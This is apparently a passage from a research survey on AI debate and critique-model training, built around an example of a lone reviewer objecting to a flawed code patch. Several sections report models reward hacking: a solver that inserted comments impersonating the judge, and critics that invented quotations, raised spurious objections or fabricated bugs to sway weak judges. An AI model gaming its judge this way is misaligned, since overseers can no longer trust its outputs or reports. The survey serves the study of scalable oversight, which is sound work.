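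In a debate of *d* rounds, the truthful prover's guaranteed payment is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), which is only 1/256 when *ρ* is 4 and *d* is 3. If a prover has only fragile arguments, the estimator can defeat them with low probabilities even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Protecting a correct objector who can't locate the flaw also lets false objections to fragile arguments succeed. The patch's author would do better to offer overlapping tests, so that the case for the patch still holds if one of them is unreliable. For mathematical proofs, where every step has to hold, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check the proof instead.

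In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a less technical account of the protocol, Barnes wrote that she didn't think it solved the examples in her original post. She read the stability condition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate. In the same discussion, Irving pointed to another condition, that the estimator must know what the prover knows. A much stronger prover could lead the debate to points where the estimator has no defence. A July 2026 revision of the technical paper corrected an error in its main theorem by redefining stability in terms of each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong.

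### A test with trained models

The theory shows that honesty is rewarded once both players have found their best strategies, but not whether training will find them. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried the 2025 protocol on Llama language models with one, three and eight billion parameters. The models debated answers to questions about long reading passages, and stronger commercial models judged the final claims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match those judgements, using a proper scoring rule that penalised the squared error of its probabilities. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning and updated it once for every five estimator updates, in line with the theoretical advice to let the estimator adapt to the prover.

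Neither player learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. The larger models did no better. Subclaims drifted from the claims they were supposed to support, and in a sample debate the estimator put every probability near 50%.

Guan and Hou diagnose an "incentive-optimization mismatch", in which rewards that would make honesty the best strategy at equilibrium fail to steer training towards it. They think the failure is structural and not just a result of small models. Their experiment can't establish that, because they tested no model above eight billion parameters, kept the debates shallow and trained on noisy verdicts. They also planted no hidden flaws, and because their prover barely changed during training, the experiment can't show how much reward a skilled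 deceptive prover would get.

The rewards seem able to teach either player only if the prover can already split claims sensibly and the judge answers consistently. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) studies learning as a theoretical problem.

### Searching without knowing where to look

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler game that might be easier to train in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent first uses the same measure, *ρ*, to check whether the argument is too fragile, and wins at once if it is. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

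Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion when most do not. At least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so a claim picked at random has a better than one in four chance of being false. If the prover had claimed only 50 papers, a single false claim could have reversed the result, and the opponent could have won by pointing out that fragility.

Over *d* rounds, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, this minimum is 1 in 64, so running about 190 debates would give at least a 95% chance of catching the lie. Splitting every claim into 99 parts would produce a tree with 970,299 end points. The objector would still probably lose any one debate, so the team would have to repeat the debate or scale up her reward, as it does when checks are rare.

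The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee against lies holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each player's best strategy whatever the other does, so the opponent no longer has to adapt to a particular prover. Li and colleagues argue that this should make training more stable, though they did not train any models.

They also prove that the protocol is *instance-optimal*. For any given tree of subclaims, no protocol that uses the judge only to answer questions can succeed with substantially fewer than *ρ*^*d* questions. The judge of the million-gate circuit needed only 23 bits because the objector could point to the faulty gate. When an objector can't locate the fault, the judge has to answer more questions.

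These guarantees cover only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win and still choose among acceptable statements to influence what else the judge learns.

The verdict depends on the accuracy of the judge's answers, which Li and colleagues' proof treats as the truth. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims at random, an honest prover would have an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190 debates. The team could require several losses before rejecting an answer, but it would then need many more debates to distinguish an honest prover, who loses 1% of them, from a dishonest one, who might lose only 2.5%.

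Repetition doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about systematic human bias, Irving called it a big issue and said that it could make the answer wrong even if people judged every branch of the argument. The narrow question about function 7 keeps the misleading comment from fooling the lead engineer, but if he then misreads function 7 itself, the fifth reviewer loses even though she pointed him to the right place.

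## Whether debate moves judges who start out wrong

The lead engineer already believes the patch is safe when the debate begins. The fifth reviewer's reward therefore depends on how often an argument changes the mind of a judge who shares the majority's mistake.

Most experiments on this question compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. Researchers usually assign the answer at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a model presents an answer and a person rates it.

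### People with the wrong belief

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five versions of an experiment. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half the participants in each version held a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In the basic version, each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

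Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, and corrected far more people than it misled. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain than its gain in accuracy. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so part of its improvement may be a return to the usual level. The final scores differ by nine points, and with groups of about 92 and 80 people, as the percentages imply, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four.

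Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues nevertheless take this result as a sign that the correction carries over.

More confident judges were more often right. Of everyone who judged after reading a debate, alone or before a group discussion, 61% were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but only 28% of judges were that confident. A team that rewards objections could act on confident verdicts and check only the others.

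In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about it in 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions. GPT-4o played all the debaters and advisers. Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% for mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptics. Debate beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges, largely because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptics, its lead was under five points and could easily be due to chance.

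The sceptics started out nearly as accurate as the others because the claims were specific, such as how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. A sceptic is therefore not necessarily a judge who starts out wrong. The figures Rahman and colleagues published let readers work out what happened after mainstream judges gave a right or wrong first answer.

| Judge's first answer | Format | Side arguing for the truth wins | Side arguing for the falsehood wins |
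|---|---|---|---|
| Right | One adviser | 91% | 61% |
| Right | Debate | 87% | 13% |
| Wrong | One adviser | 78% | 91% |
| Wrong | Debate | 43% | 57% |

With one adviser, the true and false sides argued in separate sessions, so their percentages don't add up to 100.

When the judge starts out wrong, an objector who is right wins 78% of the time unopposed and 43% of the time against an opponent. When the judge starts out right, an objector who is wrong wins 61% of the time unopposed and 13% of the time against an opponent. Adding an opponent lowers both win rates, but it lowers the rate for false objections much more.

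These rates can go into the earlier calculation of rewards and penalties. If the reward *R* equals the penalty and nobody argues back, false objections gain on average. In a debate they lose on average, but correct objections to a wrong judge also lose a little (0.43*R* − 0.57*R* = −0.14*R*). For correct objections to gain on average, the team would have to set the reward at more than about 1.3 times the penalty. It could raise the reward to about 6.5 times the penalty before false objections also gained on average.

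Confident judges were harder to correct. Across both groups, debate changed the minds of 62% of wrong judges whose initial confidence was below 40%, but only a third of those who were at least 70% confident. With judges that confident, the reward would have to be more than twice the penalty. Some of these percentages come from only about 40 sessions, and each person judged several claims, so the ratios are rough.

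### Model judges

In their tests of language models, Carro and colleagues used an instruction to give the judge the general belief. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold a true belief, debate raised its accuracy from 91% to 93%. When the belief was false, debate lowered accuracy from 13% to 8%, so debate reinforced the instructed belief in both cases. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% under a true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% under a false one.

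Results varied across the other models. With a planted false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20%, the largest correction among the commercial models, but a correct objector would still have lost four times out of five. Debate lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 17% to 6%. With no planted belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

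A planted belief doesn't imitate a real blind spot well. The model was instructed to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that held firm may have been following the first part of the instruction. The model may also have been able to give the right answer all along. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds.

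Knowledge that the critic had and the judge lacked also mattered in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The paper tested debate on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual grid puzzles, with a critic that could agree or object. It compared debate with a fairer form of consultancy, in which the model that produced the answer argues for it and no model has to defend an answer it judges to be wrong. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

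| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points.

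The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in the three pairs that gained, but not in the other two. The judges in those two pairs also checked less for themselves once they could read a critic's argument. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, depending on the format. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%, and in the rest it mostly summarised what the debaters had said. Because the weak critics and the reduced checking occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't separate their effects.

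When these critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong answers rather than fabricating objections, especially on the puzzles. In the pairs that gained, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. Nearly all of the effect came from the critic's opening statement, since leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. This is encouraging for a lone objector, who may need only one clear statement and a judge willing to check it. But nobody had trained these critics to win, so they had little reason to invent faults.

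### Critics trained to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts supply the rewards, and *reward hacking* means learning to exploit errors in those verdicts. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. It voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes it received, and the critic's was the remaining share.

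A solver trained without a critic soon learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the relationship between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed about as strong for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not fall after it peaked.

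Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. It reached 77.3% when an answer checker set the rewards, so debate recovered 45% of the gap, though the answer-checker figure comes from a single training run. In practice the stability matters more, because a team with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

As in other zero-sum debates, a critic that confirmed a correct solution could expect to earn almost nothing. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to act as an "honest broker" and confirm sound solutions. Early in training the critics often conceded, but by the end they rarely did, with or without that instruction. They had learned to point out skipped steps, some of them real, and to quibble over the wording of the problem.

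In early runs with no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped it from dominating. The researchers think a critic trained this way will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. A word limit also restricts honest critics, however. The fifth reviewer could explain the fault in function 7 in 150 words, but a flaw that depends on how several functions interact might take more.

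When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to short replies, the critic invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed the critic. Giving the solver a chance to respond made up for some of the judge's weakness, but the solver then began using capital letters and making accusations.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. The team keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the debate, so they accept that the critic may lie, provided the solver improves. They were less happy with the shouting and the claims of "catastrophic" flaws, and report that accuracy collapsed in early runs without the length limit. The experiment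 can count as a success for training solvers, which was their aim, and still be discouraging about rewarding correct objections, because the critic earned the same for a true objection as for a false one that worked equally well.

A smaller experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to the fifth reviewer's position. They stopped training the solver and used the answer key to train only the critic. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to persuade. In either case, being able to recognise correct solutions didn't make the critic good at convincing the judge.

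Kenton and colleagues contrast their main result with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the solver's accuracy also rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. The solver in that experiment could already do most of the problems, and its reasoning length was limited. In both experiments, the solver improved while the critic became less honest. They differed in whether the judge stayed reliable, but the main experiment also used a harder task, more capable models and short critiques, so no single cause of the difference stands out.

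In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried imitating training with a method that takes less compute. For each of 28 questions in programming, puzzles and formal mathematics, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The group then calculated what would happen if each side submitted whichever of several attempts the judge scored highest. Choosing solutions this way with no critic sometimes raised the judge's approval while lowering accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic generally helped, but choosing the most persuasive critiques brought no further benefit that the group could detect.

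Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in early tests that a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver gave no benefit. The results may differ because some methods optimize the solver more strongly than others. Picking the best of ten or twenty attempts gives the solver little chance to find a trick that works on every question, while a long training run gives it many chances. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only once the solver has learned to beat an ordinary one.

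The Arcadia experiment also showed that a critic's false objections can make the judge less likely to believe a later correct one. To save money, the group switched off the models' private reasoning, so a critic often announced and retracted several supposed flaws before finding a real one. By then, the judge had grown suspicious of the critic.

### Arguments that exploit the judge's habits

Trained critics learned on their own that emphasis and length could sway a model judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether similar tactics work on people. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain a logical fallacy, or exploit *anchoring*, the tendency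 to give too much weight to whatever one hears first. Each of 369 people then read one debate and chose a suspect, earning a small bonus if they were right.

The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was statistically significant alone. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models, so an average attempt at padding or jargon would probably shift verdicts less.

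With a reward of 100 and a penalty of 20, raising the chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points is worth 0.086 × 120 ≈ 10 to an objector, about as much as the fifth reviewer's whole effort in writing her report. The gain is the same for someone making a false objection, and an honest objector who declines to use such tactics gives it up.

People were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. The difference may come from the stories, because the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. If it does come from speaking order, that would be a serious problem for objectors, who normally speak after the person they are criticising.

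Noticing the tactics seemed to help people resist them. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Of those who explained their choice, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. Neither comparison shows that training judges would work, because the people who noticed may have been more careful readers. A judge who reads function 7 is relying on something like physical evidence, so length and jargon have less influence on the decision.

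### Scoring a protocol by what honesty earns

Most of these experiments measure how often the judge is right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that this is the wrong measure for a scheme meant to make AI systems honest. Suppose a judge believes whatever a model tells it. Current models mostly answer easy questions correctly, so this judge would usually be right, but a model that lied would receive the same reward as one that told the truth.

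They propose measuring the difference between the two payoffs. An agent argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another, and the judge states a probability for the answer after each. If these probabilities are *p*ₜ for the true answer and *p*_f for the false one, the payoff gap, which they call the *agent score difference*, is

log *p*ₜ − log *p*_f.

If a judge gives the honest agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and the lying agent's answer 0.6, the gap is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. The credulous judge believes both answers completely, so the gap is zero. If the judge only rewards agreement with an opinion he already holds, and gives the truth a probability of 0.3 and the lie 0.7, the gap is log 0.3 − log 0.7 ≈ −0.85. Lying then earns a higher reward than honesty, which is a version of Prendergast's yes-man problem.

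The measure also shows why consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. A judge who always hears both sides will usually do better than one who half the time hears only the wrong side, but that doesn't establish how much either format rewards honesty. In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate had the largest gap. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide alone, apparently because talking with the adviser made the judge easier to manipulate.

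Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues created their honest and lying agents by telling models which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with trained critics suggests that a model that had learned to deceive might lie more skilfully, so this method may overstate the gap between honest and lying agents.

A large average gap can also hide a negative one when the judge starts out wrong, which is the case that matters to a correct minority. Applying the formula to the mainstream judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, with shares of verdicts in place of stated probabilities, gives a gap of 0.41 for consultancy and 1.87 for debate when the judge's first answer was right, so debate rewarded honesty far more in those cases. When the first answer was wrong, the gaps were −0.16 for consultancy and −0.27 for debate, meaning the dishonest side did better in both formats.

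If those rates held for other questions, an honest debater would win more than half the time as long as more than about 15% of possible judges started out right. The fifth reviewer would therefore have a much better chance with a judge from outside her team, where fewer people have read the comment and believed it. With the lead engineer as judge, she would still probably lose.

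## How critique models are trained and graded

Kenton and colleagues trained critics in a debate and rewarded a persuasive false objection as much as a true one. Most critique models are trained without an opponent, so their developers have to choose something else to reward.

A critique model reads a question and a proposed answer, then comments on the answer. The critic in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes an analysis of the answer's strengths and weaknesses, suggestions for improving it, and a final verdict of correct or incorrect. Another model can then use these comments to revise the answer. Developers can reward the critic in four main ways, and these would treat the fifth reviewer's objection to the image-file patch quite differently.

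| What earns the reward | What her objection earns |
|---|---|
| A verdict that matches a known label | Full reward if the label is right, nothing if the tests behind it missed the overflow |
| Detecting a bug that someone planted | Full reward if the overflow is the planted bug, probably nothing if it is another flaw |
| A better revised answer | Full reward if the reviser believes her, fixes the code and passes a test that would expose the flaw |
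| A rater's approval | Whatever a rater who has read the misleading comment thinks it deserves |

None of these rewards is based on the other reviewers' votes, but the majority's mistake can still distort the rewards through the tests, the reviser or the rater.

### Known labels and planted bugs

*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to judge whether a solution to a programming problem is correct. The model earns 1 if its verdict matches a known label and 0 if it doesn't. The label comes from running the solution on test cases. Slow tests sometimes time out and make a correct program look wrong, so the paper labels a program correct if it passes more than 80% of its tests, which means a program could fail five of 30 and still count as correct. Ruan and colleagues also discarded long test cases, which helped cut the average input from 96,208 characters to 40.

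These shortcuts suited their purpose of making models better at writing code. A small model that spent a fifth of its training on critiques scored 2.4 percentage points higher on a coding benchmark than one trained only to write programs. But the shortcuts would probably miss the overflow the fifth reviewer found, because such short inputs are unlikely to include the specially crafted file needed to trigger it. The patch would then count as correct, so approving it would earn 1 and objecting would earn 0.

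Planting a bug gives developers a known error to check critiques against. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries, some of which people had deliberately made misleading. The critiques helped readers find flaws they had overlooked. In 2024, OpenAI trained a similar model for code, called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and described them as though they had caught them in review. They also compared competing critiques, and CriticGPT learned from their preferences, so its training combined planted bugs with raters' approval.

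A critic that finds a planted bug can earn its reward even if every other reviewer approved the code. But if it finds a real flaw that nobody planted, the grader may judge the flaw to be made up. Critics do make up flaws. Pushing CriticGPT to report more bugs also made it invent more, and its developers used a search procedure to choose a balance between reporting more bugs and inventing fewer.

### When most objections are false

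The harm from invented bugs depends on how often the answers are flawed. Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 answers, of which 2% are flawed. It catches 80% of the flawed answers and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound ones.

| | Critic objects | Critic approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound answers | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All answers | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 objections are right, so a judge who rejected them all unread would be right about three times out of four. If checking an objection takes him an hour and catching a flaw saves three hours, he spends 65 hours to save 48. He has good reason to stop reading, and once he does, the 16 correct objections go unrewarded too.

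The same critic would look excellent on a test set with 500 flawed answers and 500 sound ones. It would make 400 correct objections and 25 false ones, so 94% of its objections would be right. Developers have a good reason to train on balanced sets like this, because rewarding correct verdicts on answers with the natural rate of flaws could teach the critic to approve everything. On the 1,000 ordinary answers, the critic's verdict is right 947 times, but a critic that approved everything would be right 980 times.

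A more sensitive critic may be even easier to ignore. If it caught 95% of flaws but objected to 15% of sound answers, only 19 of its 166 objections, or about 11%, would be right. For half of the original critic's objections to be right, the share of sound answers it objects to would have to fall from 5% to about 1.6%.

The team could instead act only when a second, equally good critic raises the same objection. If the two critics err independently, about 13 correct objections and two or three false ones would remain, so about 84% would be right. But the team would then ignore every objection raised by only one critic, including the fifth reviewer's. The second opinion would also be less useful than this calculation suggests if the critics' errors were correlated.

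### Rewarding a better revision

Xie and colleagues train a critic with a method called CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning). One model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the first model revises it. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, the critic learns to imitate critiques that a model wrote after seeing test results, although the critic doesn't see those results.

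CTRL scores several critiques of the same program against one another, which favours a rare insight. It subtracts the group's average reward from each critique's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If only one of eight critiques leads to a working program, that critique scores about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If none of them does, all eight score zero, so a correct objection that the reviser can't act on earns no more than a nonsensical one.

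On CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, the results were as follows. The last two columns are shares of all programs.

| Critic | Correct after revision | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Same model, untrained as a critic | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| After imitation | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
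| The same, with three rounds of revision | 15.2% | 8.1% | 0.9% |

Only 7.9% of the programs were correct to begin with, and the critic trained by imitation ruined more than a third of those. Reinforcement learning cut this to about one in nine. It barely changed how well the critic distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones, so most of the benefit seems to have come from better advice.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding only the revised answer can make a critic too conservative. Critics trained on school mathematics problems and rewarded whenever the revised answer was right learned to protect correct answers but hardly improved at fixing wrong ones, because they encouraged the reviser to leave answers alone. Rewarding the change in correctness from the original answer to the revised one had the same effect. This makes sense because the critic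 can't affect the original answer's score, so subtracting it doesn't change which critique gets the highest reward.

Xi and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for getting a wrong answer corrected and 0.2 for keeping a right one. Those critics became too aggressive. They got more wrong answers corrected but still caused right answers to be changed to wrong ones. Under all three rewards, the critics became better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues suspect this happened because none of the rewards depended directly on the critic's own verdict.

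The remedy trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. In the second, it receives 1 if the revised answer is right and another 0.2 if its own verdict is right, with a penalty for diverging too far from the first-stage model.

A small calculation shows how these rewards affect an unpopular objection. Let *p* be the critic's confidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose an objection leads the reviser to fix a wrong answer with probability *g* and to spoil a right one with probability *b*, while approval leaves the answer unchanged. When only the revised answer counts, objecting beats approving if *pg* > (1 − *p*)*b*, or *p* > *b*/(*g* + *b*). A reviser who shares the majority's mistake will often dismiss a correct objection, so *g* will be low and the critic will need more confidence to object. With *b* = 0.4,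 and leaving out the penalty for drifting, *p* must exceed 0.4/(*g* + 0.4).

| Reward | Receptive reviser (*g* = 0.2) | Sceptical reviser (*g* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Revised answer only | 67% | 89% |
| 1 for a correction, 0.2 for keeping a right answer | 29% | 62% |
| Second stage of Critique-RL | 60% | 71% |

When the reviser is sceptical and the reward depends only on the revised answer, the fifth reviewer's 90% confidence is barely enough to justify objecting. Critique-RL's extra 0.2 reward gives her a comfortable margin, because she earns it for being right even if the reviser ignores her. Giving that reward requires someone to know whether the patch was flawed.

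On MATH, a set of competition problems, a small model answered 36.9% correctly without a critic, 46.1% with a critic trained by the CTRL method and 48.6% with one trained by Critique-RL. The critic's verdicts improved more, from 69.3% correct under CTRL to 82.8% under Critique-RL. Skipping the first stage of Critique-RL lowered the final score by only one point, and leaving the critic's verdict out of the second stage lowered it by 1.3 points. Rewarding verdicts therefore made the critic a better judge but improved the answers only modestly.

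### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A critic can give the right verdict without finding the flaw. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate about 10,000 critiques, all with correct verdicts. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the model's verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8%. But answers revised with its advice were right only 15.0% of the time, compared with 14.4% without any critique. Many correct verdicts rested on flawed or superficial reasoning, and the advice was often vague.

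Suppose a critic rejects the image-file patch because one of its variables has a confusing name. The patch does have a flaw, the overflow, so a reward based only on the verdict gives this critic full credit. The author then renames the variable and leaves the overflow in place. Training also makes complaints about names more likely, even though they will be just as common on sound code. The fifth reviewer, who traced the callers, gets no more reward than this critic despite doing much more work.

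RefCritic's reward partly distinguishes the two. The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict. If it correctly rejects a wrong solution, it also earns a bonus proportional to the share of revised solutions that are right. A correct objection therefore earns at least 1 even when the reviser can't use it, and more when it leads to a fix. The complaint about the variable's name would still earn 1, but probably no bonus.

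Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone raised accuracy after revision from 14.4% to 18.5%, and adding the bonus raised it to 21.2%. For a stronger model, the verdict reward raised accuracy from 49.1% to 55.1%, and the bonus added only 1.2 points. Rewarding verdicts can therefore teach useful criticism but doesn't guarantee it.

To check whether a critic has found the real flaw, researchers need answers with known flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five collections covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts marked or described the errors in the flawed solutions. A model then had to classify each solution as correct or incorrect and identify the error in any incorrect one. Another model compared the first model's explanation with the expert's.

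Part of the programming collection tests models as judges. Each item contains a program and an argument about whether it works, and the model has to assess the argument. The best model scored 0.97 out of 1 at telling good arguments from bad ones, on a measure that combines precision and coverage. It correctly explained what was wrong with 76.8% of the bad arguments. When an argument gave the right verdict on the program but misidentified its errors, the best model could explain the problem only 40.1% of the time. A judge like this would have little basis for withholding a reward from the flawed arguments it couldn't explain.

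Human experts did worse, at 59.6% and 26.4%. Recchia and colleagues note that experts often disagreed about these explanations, so some of the apparent failures may be due to ambiguous items. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. A developer who scored only verdicts would still have missed most of this weakness.

### Raters who have already seen the answer

When no label or test is available, developers usually rely on a rater's approval. The rater has normally read the answer before any criticism of it, which may make them reluctant to believe the critic. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to contrary information. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs.

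In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied both with 106 freelancers, who answered questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first said how confident they were in each, then read an answer from GPT-4 and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions from the same model to guide their research.

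After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so the research was of some use. But they ended up right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, about as often as if they had accepted every answer, since the model was right 75% of the time.

Their written explanations suggest why. Participants who found nothing that specifically contradicted the model often took this as evidence that it was right. The list of questions helped little, since experts who reviewed the lists for the wrong answers thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

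A rater who reads the patch, looks around the code and finds no problem may likewise be harder to persuade than if he had never looked. The study included no critic, so we can't tell from it how often a specific objection would overcome this effect. An objection such as "Function 7 doesn't check the length" gives a rater something definite to look up, which the participants often lacked. They were also non-experts working with a model from 2023. Recchia and colleagues say that a judge would ideally not know which side the model favours, but someone reviewing a patch almost certainly knows that its author thinks it works.

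### Objections to research plans

A test can settle most disputes about code, but experts may not agree on whether an objection to a research plan is right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance.

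The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's revised preferences with those of researchers in the other pair, so that people who had persuaded each other would not count as agreeing. Agreement was 68% among preferences held with strong confidence, but these made up fewer than one in five. Across all preferences, agreement was 49% after discussion.

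Recordings of the discussions showed why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. An objector who points out a misreading or a forgotten paper can show at once that she is right. If she thinks that a technique won't generalise, only the experiment can show whether she is right, and her objection may stop anyone from running it.

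Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Most others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little.

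Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points. A critic graded by such a model could score higher by addressing the prompt more directly, without improving its objection.

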